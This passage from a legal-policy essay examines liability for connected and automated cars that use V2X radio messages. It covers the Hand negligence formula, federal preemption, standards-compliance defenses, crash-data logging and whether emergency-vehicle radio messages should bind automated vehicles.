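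The tugs could have received forecasts that were already on the air, whereas a V2X receiver today would usually pick up nothing. The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later supplied a formula that shows how much this matters. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size.

Under NHTSA's model, equipping every car would save about 1,200 lives a year in crashes between two cars. Each crash involves two cars, so among 250 million cars, one car's share of these preventable deaths is 2 × 1,200 / 250 million, or about one in 100,000 a year. At $13 million per life, close to the U.S. Department of Transportation's value, that share is worth roughly $125 a year, or about $1,900 over 15 years.

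But if only 1% of cars have a radio, the benefit falls to $19, far below NHTSA's cost estimate of $135 to $301. The benefit exceeds the cost, as Hand's test requires, once roughly 7 to 16% of cars have one. The threshold would be lower if the calculation included injuries, and higher for an automated car that already avoids some of these crashes.

On these numbers, leaving out V2X is not negligent today, but it could become negligent even if the law does not change. The hidden cyclist's case depends on other numbers, such as how many vehicles and junctions share what their sensors detect. The answer is similar under the EU directive. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, but the safety the public is entitled to expect can rise as the equipment becomes more common.

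American carmakers might argue that federal policy blocks such claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately written the federal rule to give carmakers a choice of restraints. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it allowed a claim over a missing propeller guard even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require guards. NHTSA's withdrawal of its V2V proposal looks more like *Sprietsma*, since the agency has no V2V rule that a verdict could conflict with.

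### Is compliance a defense?

Under the EU directive, following every applicable standard excuses a car maker for a defect only if the maker could not have both obeyed the law and avoided the defect. Following a voluntary standard does not excuse a defect. Breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption that the product was defective, if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

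American courts usually treat compliance with a standard as evidence that a jury may weigh, and under federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard does not exempt a maker from common-law liability. Some states give compliance more weight. In Texas, compliance with a mandatory federal safety standard that covers the risk creates a presumption in the maker's favor, which the victim can rebut. Compliance with an SAE profile that no federal agency has made mandatory would not create this presumption.

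Makers can reasonably argue for stronger legal protection, because verdicts from different juries could lead them to apply a common standard differently. If a court held one maker liable for reporting the position of a vehicle's front edge, as the European standard requires, that maker might report the center instead, and other makers' cars would then misjudge where its vehicles are.

However, the argument for a compliance defense applies only to a limited extent. A maker whose vans routinely broadcast positions that were half a minute old would comply with the European awareness standard, but it would be absurd to excuse the maker when somebody relied on one of those positions. Standards also leave many safety decisions open, and the companies that would benefit from the defense have the most influence on the wording of the standards.

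Courts should therefore treat the interface separately from the rest of the system. Compliance should protect a company's use of the standard message format, reference point and message meanings, because a company cannot improve these alone without losing compatibility. It should count only as a minimum for sensor quality, clock accuracy, checks on received data and the decision to brake, all of which a company can improve without anyone else's agreement. The signal crash happened because the car relied on a message that was correctly formatted but should not have been trusted.

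### Records that could show what went wrong

To find out why the car entered on red, an investigator needs records of the color the lamp showed, the message the roadside unit sent, and what the car received, detected and decided. These records belong to different organizations.

The 2022 version of the EU regulation requires an automated vehicle to log events such as collisions, emergency maneuvers and failures, and to make them readable through a standard interface. The required events do not include received V2X messages. The time stamps may be wrong by up to a second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 11 meters. This is accurate enough to show whether the car crossed on red if the traffic light had been red for eight seconds, but not if it changed just before the car reached the line. If the investigator retrieves the data together with data from the car's crash recorder, the time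 of day is omitted for privacy, which makes the data harder to match with the signal controller's log.

German law is more useful here because it requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data in situations such as crashes and near misses. These data include commands and information that the vehicle received from outside, as well as connection data such as delay.

Digital signatures would make these records unusually strong evidence. If the car stores the complete signed message, the road operator can hardly deny that its unit sent it, and the car maker cannot have altered it afterward. Storing the signal messages from the 30 seconds before a crash takes only 120 kilobytes, at ten messages a second and 400 bytes each.

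A common log format would help victims most, because a carmaker can read its own logs, while a cyclist has to pay an expert for each proprietary format. Under the EU directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and present it in an understandable form, but they cannot order it to produce a message that nobody stored. If the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, courts presume that the product was defective.

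The draft global regulation also required manufacturers to provide safety data in standard formats and explain how to interpret them, according to Sidley. The UN group that takes over this work must propose its first amendments by October 2027 and the final ones by October 2028, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The group could add to these data any received messages that influenced the car's driving, and time stamps accurate to a tenth of a second. Roadside units would need matching rules, which vehicle regulations cannot impose.

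### Should a radio message be able to give an order?

The legal duty to clear the way for a fire engine depends on its lights and siren. German traffic law requires drivers to clear the way at once when they notice a flashing blue light together with a siren. The Vienna Convention and American state laws also refer to lights and sound. If a building blocks both, the law does not specifically require a car that has received the fire engine's radio message to yield, although ignoring the message might still be negligent.

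The UN's draft guidance for automated vehicles follows the same tradition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers instructions from police and other road safety agents, such as to pull over or avoid a road. It lists lights, sirens, audio messages and written signs as ways to give these instructions, but not radio messages.

A California law gives legal effect to one kind of digital message. From July 2026, emergency officials can send a robotaxi company a message that marks off an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Because the message goes over a network to the company, it works better for keeping cars away from a burning building than for clearing a junction that a fire engine will reach in seven seconds.

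Giving a direct message legal effect would tell developers exactly what their cars have to do. One objection is that a forged message could then stop traffic. Another is unfairness, since nobody can obey an order without receiving it, and a duty that falls only on equipped vehicles might deter people from buying the equipment. Limits on the rule could answer most of this:

1. The order counts only if the sender's certificate gives it an emergency role, and misuse is an offense.
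2. It binds only automated vehicles that have received and verified it. Human drivers keep their present duties.
3. It can require a car to stop, wait or make room, but never entitles it to proceed as if it had priority. If a car has to edge over a stop line on red to clear the way, the traffic code should permit this expressly, at walking pace.
4. The fire engine still uses its lights and siren and may not assume that others have received the message.

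The third limit matters most for signals. The law could require a car to stop for a broadcast red even if its camera detected green, but it should never let a broadcast green override a red lamp. If this had been the law at the time of the signal crash, the maker could not have claimed that its car was following the road operator's instructions.

Digital traffic rules lead to the same result more slowly. The European Commission reports that EU rules now require providers of real-time traffic information to include official restrictions that authorities have published as data, and that ISO is working on a standard for electronic traffic regulations. For now, the physical sign prevails if it differs from the data. A speed limit that exists only as data would be unfair to anyone without a receiver, so legislators should keep physical signs for as long as people drive.

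The next phase of the UN work lists connectivity and priority vehicles as separate items. If the group took them together, it could decide how an automated car must respond to a verified request to yield. National traffic codes would still have to create the duty to yield, but they could all refer to the same message.
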